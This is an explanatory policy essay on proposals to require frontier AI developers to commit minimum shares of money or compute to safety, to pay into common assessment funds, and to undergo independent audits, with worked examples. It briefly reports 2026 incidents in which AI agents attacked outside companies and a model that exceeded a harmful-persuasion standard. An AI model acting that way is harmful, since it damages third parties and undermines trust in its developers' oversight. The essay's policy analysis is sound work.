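# Shared safety obligations for frontier AI developers: minimum spending, common funds and audits set by computing power

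## What a shared safety obligation would require, and of whom

In October 2026, Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, the developers would also have to publish what they invest and undergo independent verification.

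The question is whether each company should decide for itself how much effort to put into safety, or whether all of them should owe a fixed measure. US companies now mostly decide for themselves. A few states require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The heads of the leading firms also signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, but it is a voluntary commitment (a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep), as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) shows. Neither the state rules nor the accord sets how much effort a company must put into safety.

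### Who would owe it

The obligation would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are only a handful, and most drafters try to write rules that cover only them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Congressman Franklin backs the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, because it leaves startups alone.

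Drafters usually use size to decide which companies to cover. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has proposed rules for firms that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Size is a stand-in for danger. In the findings of SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too and that the state may then need another law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

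### Where the money and the compute go

A frontier developer pays researchers and engineers. It also pays for training runs, the long computations that produce a new model; for the many smaller experiments that staff use to decide what to try next; and for external inference, which means running finished models for paying customers. Apart from salaries, most of this money goes to compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI models.

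Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. It is hard to separate out in that budget. Safety researchers are on the same payroll as everyone else, and their experiments compete for the same chips as capabilities research, which aims to make systems able to do more. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for scientific work done ahead of time or for monitoring a model while it runs. The group also expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, which makes it hard to write a required percentage for safety into law.

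The basic unit for compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take an imaginary model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

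6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. A compute threshold is a total number of operations, set in law, above which a duty applies. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make government testing mandatory for any developer whose systems exceed such a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

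A threshold decides whether a company owes anything. How much it owes is a separate matter, and there it pays to ask what a percentage is a percentage *of*. AI Futures Project suggests that companies should eventually have to spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. A quarter sounds milder than the demand, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers made in 2023, that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. It is much heavier. Once customers have taken their 70 units out of every 100, safety gets 25 of the remaining 30, or about 83% of the compute left for research of any kind. (Compute and money are different things, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.)

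### What a rule could demand

Becker's bill and the 25% floor are both versions of a minimum safety share, the lowest percentage of a developer's research money, staff or compute that must go to safety. Both are rules on inputs, and an input rule can also set a ceiling. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that California be able to cap the compute a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, with quarterly reports on how the company divides its compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a softer approach, which is to set a risk threshold for automated AI research and give companies that pass it incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work.

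A law could instead make developers pay into a common fund, which a body that none of them controls would spend on safety work or audits. California's panel came close to this with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. The proceeds would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster whose purposes include safety testing. AI Futures Project would let a company meet its safety floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which also moves resources out of the company but doesn't pool them with other developers' resources.

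Disputes over third-party audits, in which people outside a company examine its models or practices, are mostly about independence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied free, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported. By then California had enacted two laws to set up a framework for independent assessments and a public registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November panel went further and suggested that state officials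 might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

The duty to publish has advanced furthest. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to report to the state when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. New York and Illinois have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Reporting deadlines are getting shorter. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, and California's panel wants 48. Becker's bill would also require companies to disclose how much they spend on safety, which these frameworks and reports do not show.

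### Rules on inputs and rules on results

A safety rule can govern a developer's inputs, meaning the money, people and chips it commits, or its results, meaning how dangerous its finished systems are. A company could meet any input rule and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. It could also spend very little and do no harm, because its models are weak or because it got lucky.

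Audits and publication can support either kind of rule. An auditor who checks a company's chip records to see whether 25% of the work was safety research is enforcing an input rule. An auditor who judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough is enforcing something close to a result. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, audits under Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. Those audits therefore do neither, and a company with a weak framework could pass.

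AI Futures Project's proposed cap on risk is the purest example of a results rule. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average the estimates and require the company to stay below a limit. The group's example is roughly 1% a month, which it admits is enormous; US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The developer would presumably argue its side with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Since nobody can wait for the catastrophe and then measure it, a results rule has to rely on forecasts, and it is only as good as the assessors who make them. A rule on compute shares is cruder but easier to check.

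A duty of care lies between the two. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported. Such a rule would judge developers' conduct without setting a budget or a level of risk.

Sources disagree over whether any proposal in Congress includes a results rule. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This looks right for the state laws but too strong for proposals. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says the FRONTIER Act sets that standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom is not neutral, having long championed this model of auditing,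 but Transformer described the audits in the bill's June draft in much the same way. ARI's case is stronger on enforcement. Transformer reported that the June draft gave no one the power to make a company follow its auditor's advice, although an aide to one of the sponsors promised that the final bill would. Under the bill as introduced, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even Fathom wants the government to have tools that work earlier.

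### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In California, Newsom has drafted legislation based on his panel's report and wants it passed before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

| Proposal | What it measures | Who pays | Who checks | Status | Described by |
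|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Act (California) | Percentage of research that goes to safety | Each developer, for its own work | Independent verifiers | Bill, announced | KALW |
| Compute floors | Share of compute: 70% external inference, 25% published safety research (starting near 5%) | Each developer, for its own work or by donation | Auditors with extensive internal access | Paper | AI Futures Project |
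| Risk cap | Estimated risk of catastrophe, for example 1% a month | Each developer, through whatever lowers the estimate | Several outside assessors | Paper | AI Futures Project |
| California panel's plan | Compliance with state standards; compute used to automate AI research; incidents | Developers, including a surcharge on audit fees | State-licensed auditors | Recommendations, with a bill in draft | CalMatters |
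| SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework; critical incidents | Each developer | The state, which receives the incident reports; no outside audit | Law | California State Assembly |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Whether a company follows its own framework | Each developer | Outside auditors | Law | Transformer |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate; incidents | Each developer | Verifiers with a federal licence | Bill | Fathom |
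| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Model tests, safety plans, incidents | Each developer | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Draft bill | Baker Botts |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | Training compute, then performance in government tests | Government runs the testing programme | Department of Energy | Bill | Biometric Update |
| White House accord | Whether internal and external auditors assess safety | Each signatory | Those auditors | Promise | AP |

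An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030. According to the State Assembly's analysis, the bill's author dropped the requirement to address opponents' objections.

### Three senses of "share"

People who call for companies to "share" the safety burden can mean different things. One meaning is that each company sets aside a percentage of its research spending for safety. If three developers spend $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion a year on research, a 10% rule would require them to spend $600 million, $300 million and $100 million on safety, each in its own laboratory and under its own managers.

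If "share" means a cost divided among companies, the same three might together owe $1 billion to a common fund. If the cost is divided in proportion to research spending, each company owes the same amount as before, but an outside body decides how the money is spent. If it is divided equally, each owes about $333 million, which is a third of the smallest company's research budget and under 6% of the largest's.

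"Share" can also mean disclose, as in telling regulators, rivals or the public what went wrong or what the safety researchers found. Disclosure takes little compute but can expose a company's secrets. The AI Futures Project floor requires both a percentage and disclosure, since safety research counts only if the company publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A developer that passed off capabilities research as safety research to meet its quota would pay for all of that work and then have to publish results its competitors could use.

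Supporters and opponents of a fixed obligation disagree about whether safety spending, safety staff and incidents can be counted accurately enough to put a number in a law, and whether forcing companies to do more of what the law counts would make AI systems safer. They also disagree about whether companies have kept their voluntary promises to the US government.

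## The case for a minimum share of money or computing power

A developer that spends an extra billion dollars on safety research pays the full cost, but if the work prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects are outsiders. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, and they expect companies to supply too little of anything that produces one. Haykel makes this argument about AI in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the advocacy group ARI. Haykel writes that developers invest far more in making their systems capable than in making them secure, because the public gets much of the benefit of security research and the developer may see no direct return.

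Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down to do safety work can lose customers to one that doesn't. Haykel's example is OpenAI, whose safety testers reportedly rushed their evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024 so that the company could keep its market advantage. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion. This is consistent with the argument, but it is only one case, and companies also rush tests for reasons other than competition.

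### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two companies, Ash and Birch, each have a research budget of $10 billion a year. Each can spend either $3 billion or $1 billion of it on safety, and the rest goes to capabilities.

If both developers choose the same safety budget, their products are equally good, so they split the customers and each earns $10 billion. If only one cuts its safety budget to $1 billion, it builds the better product and takes $4 billion of business from the other, so it earns $14 billion and its rival earns $6 billion.

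Cutting safety spending also makes a disaster more likely. When both companies spend $3 billion on safety, the chance of a disaster in any year is 5%, and it rises by 10 percentage points for each company that cuts. A disaster at either company would do $400 billion of damage. Each company would bear $20 billion of that in lawsuits and lost business, whichever of them caused it, and the public would bear the other $360 billion.

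The table gives each company's earnings minus its own expected loss from a disaster, in billions of dollars.

| | Birch spends $3 billion on safety | Birch spends $1 billion on safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash spends $3 billion on safety** | Ash 9, Birch 9 | Ash 3, Birch 11 |
| **Ash spends $1 billion on safety** | Ash 11, Birch 3 | Ash 5, Birch 5 |

In the top right cell, for instance, Birch earns $14 billion and faces a 15% chance of losing $20 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, which leaves $11 billion.

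If Birch spends $3 billion on safety, Ash gets $9 billion by matching it and $11 billion by cutting its own safety spending. If Birch cuts, Ash gets $3 billion by still spending and $5 billion by cutting too. Ash therefore gets $2 billion more by cutting whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut and get $5 billion each, though each would have got $9 billion if both had kept spending. The public loses much more than either of them, since its expected loss rises from $18 billion a year to $90 billion.

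The temptation is so strong because most of the expected damage falls on others. A single cut adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a $400 billion disaster, or $40 billion of expected damage. The company that makes the cut bears $2 billion of that and wins $4 billion of business.

If a law requires both companies to spend at least 30% of their research budgets on safety, neither has to worry that the other will spend less, and each gets 9. The law leaves both better off, so a company might sensibly lobby for a law that restricts its own spending, as long as the law also restricts its rival's.

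A percentage also preserves competitors' relative positions. If Birch's research budget were only $5 billion, Ash would have twice as much as Birch to spend on capabilities both before and after a 30% rule. Requiring the same flat sum from both would put Birch further behind.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that an extra $2 billion of safety spending lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If the spending didn't reduce the risk, the law would protect nobody. Most of the dispute is about this assumption, which arithmetic can't settle.

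The table also assumes that capabilities research only moves customers from one company to another, so it leaves out the benefits lost when a minimum slows that research. The loss could be large, because a better model may bring in new customers or help scientists find a drug.

A third assumption is that companies bear little of the damage they cause. If a disaster cost each company $50 billion instead of $20 billion, cutting safety spending would add $5 billion to a company's expected loss and win it only $4 billion of business, so neither company would cut. Stricter liability could therefore prevent some of the cuts that a minimum is meant to prevent. According to Insurance Journal, the researchers who called in 2023 for a third of research budgets to go to safety also asked governments to make companies legally liable for harms from frontier systems that the companies could reasonably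 have foreseen and prevented. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and the disasters that worry these researchers most could cost far more than that. Customers could also remove the incentive to cut if enough of them avoided companies that skimped on safety.

The example also covers only one year, but real companies compete year after year. Ash gains $2 billion by cutting this year. If Birch responds by cutting too, Ash gets $4 billion less in every later year than if neither had cut. Two patient companies that could see each other's budgets might therefore keep to 30% without a law. AI Futures Project sees a similar chance for companies that all trust the same risk assessments, but it calls such an arrangement very fragile because any one of them could defect. A company that expects to pull decisively ahead has less reason to fear retaliation, since it may not expect a later round.

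In September 2026, legislators Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They did not want the companies to keep racing while governments caught up, according to the California State Senate, but they stressed that such an agreement would not replace legislation.

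Finally, the law in the example covers every serious rival. A third company outside its reach could take customers from both Ash and Birch, and for American developers the most obvious such rivals are in China. Haykel points out that the wish to stay ahead of hostile countries adds to the commercial pressure to put capabilities first. AI Futures Project thinks the United States has some room to slow down. It puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It attributes much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in the United States and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American companies could speed up again.

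These are the group's own estimates, and they support only a temporary slowdown. The group says domestic rules could gain about a year at most if China did not do the same. But the estimates matter more for a rule that sharply cuts capabilities research than for one that moves a few percent of a budget, because the smaller change would reduce American companies' lead by much less.

### Paying companies instead of compelling them

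Someone can accept the argument about externalities and still prefer a subsidy to a mandate. Haykel proposes a voluntary 25% tax credit for developers that increase their spending on security and responsible development from one year to the next. To qualify, they would also have to publish their findings and keep an up-to-date public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

Despite its name, the credit may be worth less than a conventional tax credit. In Haykel's illustration, a developer with $1 billion of income spends $40 million on qualifying research and may then exempt a quarter of that amount, $10 million, from its taxable income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this saves $2.1 million, or about 5% of what the developer spent. A conventional 25% credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million.

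Even the conventional version of the credit would not be enough for Ash and Birch. A quarter of a $3 billion safety budget is $750 million, while cutting is worth $2 billion. The gain from cutting might be much smaller in a real market, and then a credit could be enough. But a subsidy has to exceed that gain, and nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. A minimum avoids this problem because it removes the option to cut.

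### Where one third came from

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed the best-known minimum in October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. They wanted both companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

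The phrase "ethical use" broadens this demand. A company could presumably count work on bias or privacy towards the third, along with work to prevent a catastrophe. It could therefore meet the demand while spending rather little on the dangers that prompted it. Haykel's list of research that would qualify for the tax credit is just as broad and includes fairness and data privacy.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a later version of the paper published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the figure. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had also called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research money on safety, in a statement after its first meeting in October 2023. The statement is not fully independent support for the figure, because Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell signed it and also co-wrote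 the paper.

The paper justifies the figure on the grounds that safety funding should be comparable to funding for capabilities. A third only partly achieves this, since it leaves two dollars for capabilities for every dollar spent on safety. The paper doesn't derive the figure from an estimate of how much safety work the world needs.

The right share probably can't be calculated yet, because nobody has measured how much each extra dollar of safety research lowers the risk. In the Ash and Birch example, raising spending from $1 billion to $3 billion is clearly worthwhile because it avoids $40 billion of expected damage per company. But the example doesn't show whether $5 billion would be better still.

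Supporters of a minimum could argue that current effort is so low that the exact target hardly matters. The *Science* version estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Publications are a rough guide to budgets, particularly for companies that keep much of their research private. Still, if the true share of spending were near that range, a minimum of either 10% or 33% would mean a large increase, and the choice between them could wait.

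### The AI Futures Project's plan

AI Futures Project proposed a minimum for safety for a different purpose in a plan it published in August 2026. The group wants to slow AI development while AI systems take over the work of building their successors, and the minimum is one of the tools it proposes. It wrote the plan in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The group describes its proposals as tentative and credits Evan Hubinger with inspiring the safety minimum. Hubinger heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which involves looking for weaknesses in the company's own safety methods, and says that his posts do not represent Anthropic's positions.

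The plan would begin with pilots. In one, the government and the companies would test a requirement to spend a minimum share of compute on safety, set between 5% and 20%. The group considers this the most directly useful of the pilots it proposes. The government and the companies need the practice because nobody has yet worked out the details of the duty to publish.

The group would introduce the heavier version, with 70% of compute for external inference and 25% for safety, by the time AI development reaches a milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The members' median estimates for when this milestone will arrive range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow development aggressively before then.

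The external inference minimum lets developers keep earning revenue while reducing the compute available for research. It also opens a loophole, because an outside company could use a developer's model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. To close the loophole, developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

The safety minimum would start at around 5% of compute. The group chose this figure so that little would go wrong even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Officials would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety results without much progress in capabilities, then raise the minimum to about 25%. The last 5% would have to cover all capabilities research, including training runs, experiments and any AI systems that do the research.

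The group would prefer that auditors check the percentages, but it thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Meanwhile, the government would learn to measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages in response.

Either minimum alone could slow development if it were high enough. An external inference minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, which the group keeps in reserve as a stopgap. The group prefers to combine the two minimums because it thinks this balances safety with feasibility.

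The table below converts the safety minimums into shares of the compute that remains after external inference, to make them easier to compare with the researchers' one third. The 70% column follows the plan, and the 40% column shows a hypothetical company that serves fewer customers.

| Safety minimum, as a share of all compute | Share of remaining compute, if 40% goes to customers | Share of remaining compute, if 70% goes to customers |
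|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 42% | 83% |

The top of the pilot range amounts to a third of the imaginary company's research compute, so even a pilot could roughly match the 2023 demand.

The group used its own forecasting model to estimate how much the heavier version would slow progress. It assumed that the minimums take effect when companies reach Automated Coder, that the remaining 5% of compute goes to capabilities, and that the safety research speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Capabilities therefore effectively get 10% of compute, as if the law had required the other 90% to go to external inference.

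That second 5% is a fifth of safety compute. If none of the safety work helped capabilities, the effective share would be 5%. If all of it did, the share would be 30%, three times what the group modelled. The true figure would depend on whether the duty to publish discourages companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research. The reliability of the results also depends on the group's other inputs, which were the median assumptions of two of its members.

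In the model, most of the extra time from fixed shares comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group considers this a defect because it would rather have the time later, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. The group found the opposite pattern for a rule that would let companies use AI systems for AI research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier. That rule slows progress less at low levels of capability and more at high ones.

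The group would prefer a cap on estimated risk, but it admits that compute shares have some advantages. They apply to every frontier developer equally, so a government could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute records would also make it easier to expose an official who took a bribe to overlook a breach than one who gave a dishonest judgement about risk. The group also worries that a risk cap would push companies to lower the danger over the next few months and neglect safety research that takes years to produce results. A safety minimum would protect the budget for that research.

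### Becker's bill

Josh Becker bases his argument for a minimum less on competition than on how poorly people understand AI. "We don't always know why it does what it does," he said when he announced the Frontier AI Safety Act. He asked whether people would board an airplane if there was a 10% chance it might crash. If developers don't understand their own systems, it makes sense to require research in particular, since caution alone would not teach them how the systems work.

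KALW reported the bill's main duties but no figure for the percentage. It is also unclear what the percentage would apply to, since "a percentage of their research" could mean money, staff, compute or a count of projects. The duty to report "those investments" publicly suggests that Becker has money in mind, though companies also invest chips and people. KALW did not report who would carry out the independent verification or what would happen to a company that fell short. Becker may not have settled these points when he announced the bill, since he also held a two-day forum with AI experts to find out what safety research companies are doing and where the gaps are.

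KALW said in one place that the bill had been introduced and in another that it was still to come. The second is probably accurate, because CalMatters reported that California's legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7, 2026.

Becker's bill is separate from Governor Newsom's plan, and the recommendations that CalMatters listed from the governor's panel do not include a minimum for safety. But the quarterly compute reports that the panel wants would give a regulator the figures to enforce a minimum based on compute. The bill also shares a drafting problem with proposals to cap AI-run research. Wiblin warns that such a cap will work only if the law defines AI research so that companies can't escape by relabelling it. Under Becker's bill, companies would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as safety.

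Timing could matter as much as the wording. According to Wiblin, a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. That is later than the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for Automated Coder. Legislators could make the law take effect on signature with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, but Wiblin expects the two-thirds requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass. If the governor called a special session, the law could pass with a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

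California is harder for developers to escape than most places, so a state law there might still cover every rival. Within limits, California's laws can apply to companies that do business in the state as well as those based there, and Wiblin doubts that the leading developers could move all their researchers out within a few months. Companies could sue instead, and one likely argument is that California is trying to regulate beyond its borders.

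### A percentage of money, staff or compute

Whether a company meets a minimum share for safety can depend on whether the law counts staff, money or compute. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, with $8 billion going to compute and $2 billion to 2,000 staff at $1 million each. Its 300 safety researchers make up 15% of the staff and use 5% of the compute. Their pay of $300 million and compute of $400 million come to 7% of the budget. The company would therefore meet a 10% minimum if the law counted staff, but not if it counted money or compute.

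Staff are the easiest of the three to count, but a safety researcher who can't get chips can't run experiments. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI until 2024, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, as Haykel notes. OpenAI had announced a year earlier that 20% of its compute would go to this work. A staff minimum would not prevent such a shortage. It would also matter less as companies handed research over to AI systems. After Automated Coder, a company could meet a generous staff quota with a few dozen people while thousands of AI agents worked on capabilities.

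A minimum share of money would cover pay, chips and grants to outside researchers, and companies already keep accounts. But a developer with its own data centres decides what to charge its teams for chips. If the imaginary company doubled the price it charged its safety researchers, their compute would cost $800 million on paper and safety's share of the budget would rise from 7% to about 11%. The company would then pass without running any extra experiments. It could also get closer to the target by giving its safety staff a raise. A law based on money would have to set the internal price of compute, for example at what outside customers pay.

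Safety and capabilities teams compete for compute, so reserving a minimum share for safety directly limits what capabilities teams can use. Auditors can also check a company's claims against its computer records. But some useful safety work, such as planning how to shut a model down or working out by hand why it misbehaved, needs hardly any chips. To meet its quota, a company might run an enormous experiment when a small one would have answered the question.

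A compute rule also has to define the total from which the safety share is calculated. If the law counts all compute, a company whose customer business doubles must do more safety research even if its capabilities research hasn't grown, but if it counts only research compute, the company has a reason to classify research as customer service. AI Futures Project deals with this by also setting a minimum for external inference and having auditors check that it is external. Becker's bill, as KALW described it, has no such rule, so a compute version of it would need a definition of research that auditors could apply.

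Becker could also base the requirement on both computing power and money. A minimum share of computing power would stop a company from giving its safety researchers too few chips, and a minimum share of money would give it a reason to hire people whose work needs very few chips.

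## The case for a common fund paid by developers

A rule that sets a minimum share for safety spending leaves the money with the company. Its managers choose the research questions and, unless the law makes them publish, who sees the results. A common fund would give those decisions to an independent body.

### Why pool the money

Suppose three developers each want tests to find out whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If each spends $20 million on its own tests, they spend $60 million on three sets that probably overlap a lot. A common fund could commission one set for $20 million. It could also pay two rival teams to build a set each, which might be wiser, since one team can catch the other's mistakes. Developers that keep their tests secret pay for duplicated work and can't compare results.

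Companies also have little reason to pay for some safety work alone. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour are hard to profit from, because any number of companies can use the same tool at once and rivals can easily copy it after release. A fund has no rivals, so it can give its results away. A duty to publish, like the one AI Futures Project wants, would also spread results, but companies would still choose the research that helped them most.

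The main argument for paying for audits from a common fund is that it makes auditors more independent. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that causes it trouble. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Many of the organisations that assess AI models are small, so losing one big client could put them out of business. Their staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. A fund that pays the assessors ends their dependence on clients' fees, but conflicts of interest from shares and future jobs need separate rules.

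A research fund can't replace a company's own safety team, because much of the work needs unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. An audit fund could more plausibly replace what companies do now, since auditors don't need to work for a developer to examine it.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay for independent assessments through a common AI Assessment Fund. They base the proposal on the German inspection association TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a system that now certifies cars and medical devices.

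Each developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending means purchases of lasting assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. It would also set minimum qualifications, such as a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, and approve assessment methods. After a set period, a company's assessor would have to hand over to a different assessor, much as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom do.

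An independent non-profit would run the fund, taking advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would get a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Over time, accreditation bodies would certify assessors, and insurers might charge developers less if they had passed a credible assessment.

Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, based on the top companies' capital spending, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. They noted that this contribution was similar to the average audit fee for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

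The estimate is already out of date. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, and would owe $110 million at a rate of 0.05%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, and would owe about $100 million. Before those increases, Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Together, the four would owe roughly $363 million a year on that amount.

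These figures are upper limits, because only spending on general-purpose AI is supposed to count and Amazon's spending also includes warehouses. Even half the total would be a lot of money for such a young profession. METR's investigation of the 2026 attacks used about $400,000 in computing credits, and $363 million would cover that amount about 900 times. Salaries would add a good deal to the cost, but the fund might still run short of qualified assessors before it ran short of money.

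### A percentage of what?

If contributions were based on capital spending, Amazon would be charged for its warehouses. A worse problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and rent is not capital spending. Amazon would owe money for a data centre in which Anthropic trains its models, while Anthropic would owe almost nothing. Amazon could pass this on in its prices, but it would also be charged for chips that serve ordinary cloud customers.

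The table shows how three imaginary developers would divide a $100 million bill under different rules. Cedar owns its data centres, Elm rents its compute, and Fir is a start-up with a large training run and hardly any customers.

| Basis of the levy | Cedar | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($99 billion, $1 billion, none) | $99 million | $1 million | $0 |
| AI revenue ($20 billion, $79 billion, $1 billion) | $20 million | $79 million | $1 million |
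| Spending on compute, owned or rented ($40 billion, $50 billion, $10 billion) | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Training compute (4 × 10²⁶, 4 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because accountants already audit it, and a company with high revenue can afford to pay. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. Fir may be training a model as risky as Elm's but would pay almost nothing until it found customers. A company like Google would also have to decide how much of its search revenue comes from AI.

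Training compute follows the risk more closely, since the largest runs tend to produce the most capable models. But a charge based on it would leave out the compute that companies use for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Developers could also reduce their bills by moving work outside the legal definition of training, for instance by having one model generate data to train another.

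Spending on compute is probably the best basis for the levy. It treats owners and renters alike, and renters can prove their spending with invoices. Data centre owners have none, so the law would have to value their chips at what outside customers pay, as it would if it required developers to spend a minimum share of their money on safety. The levy would also cover compute that serves customers, but this matters less than it would for a safety quota, because the aim is only to divide the fund's cost among developers.

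### Two levies that already exist

The EU charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission divides its costs among the platforms according to their average number of monthly users in the EU. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund uses the same percentage but applies it to capital spending. A developer with $100 billion of capital spending and $10 billion of net income would owe the fund $50 million, while the EU's cap would limit its fee to $5 million.

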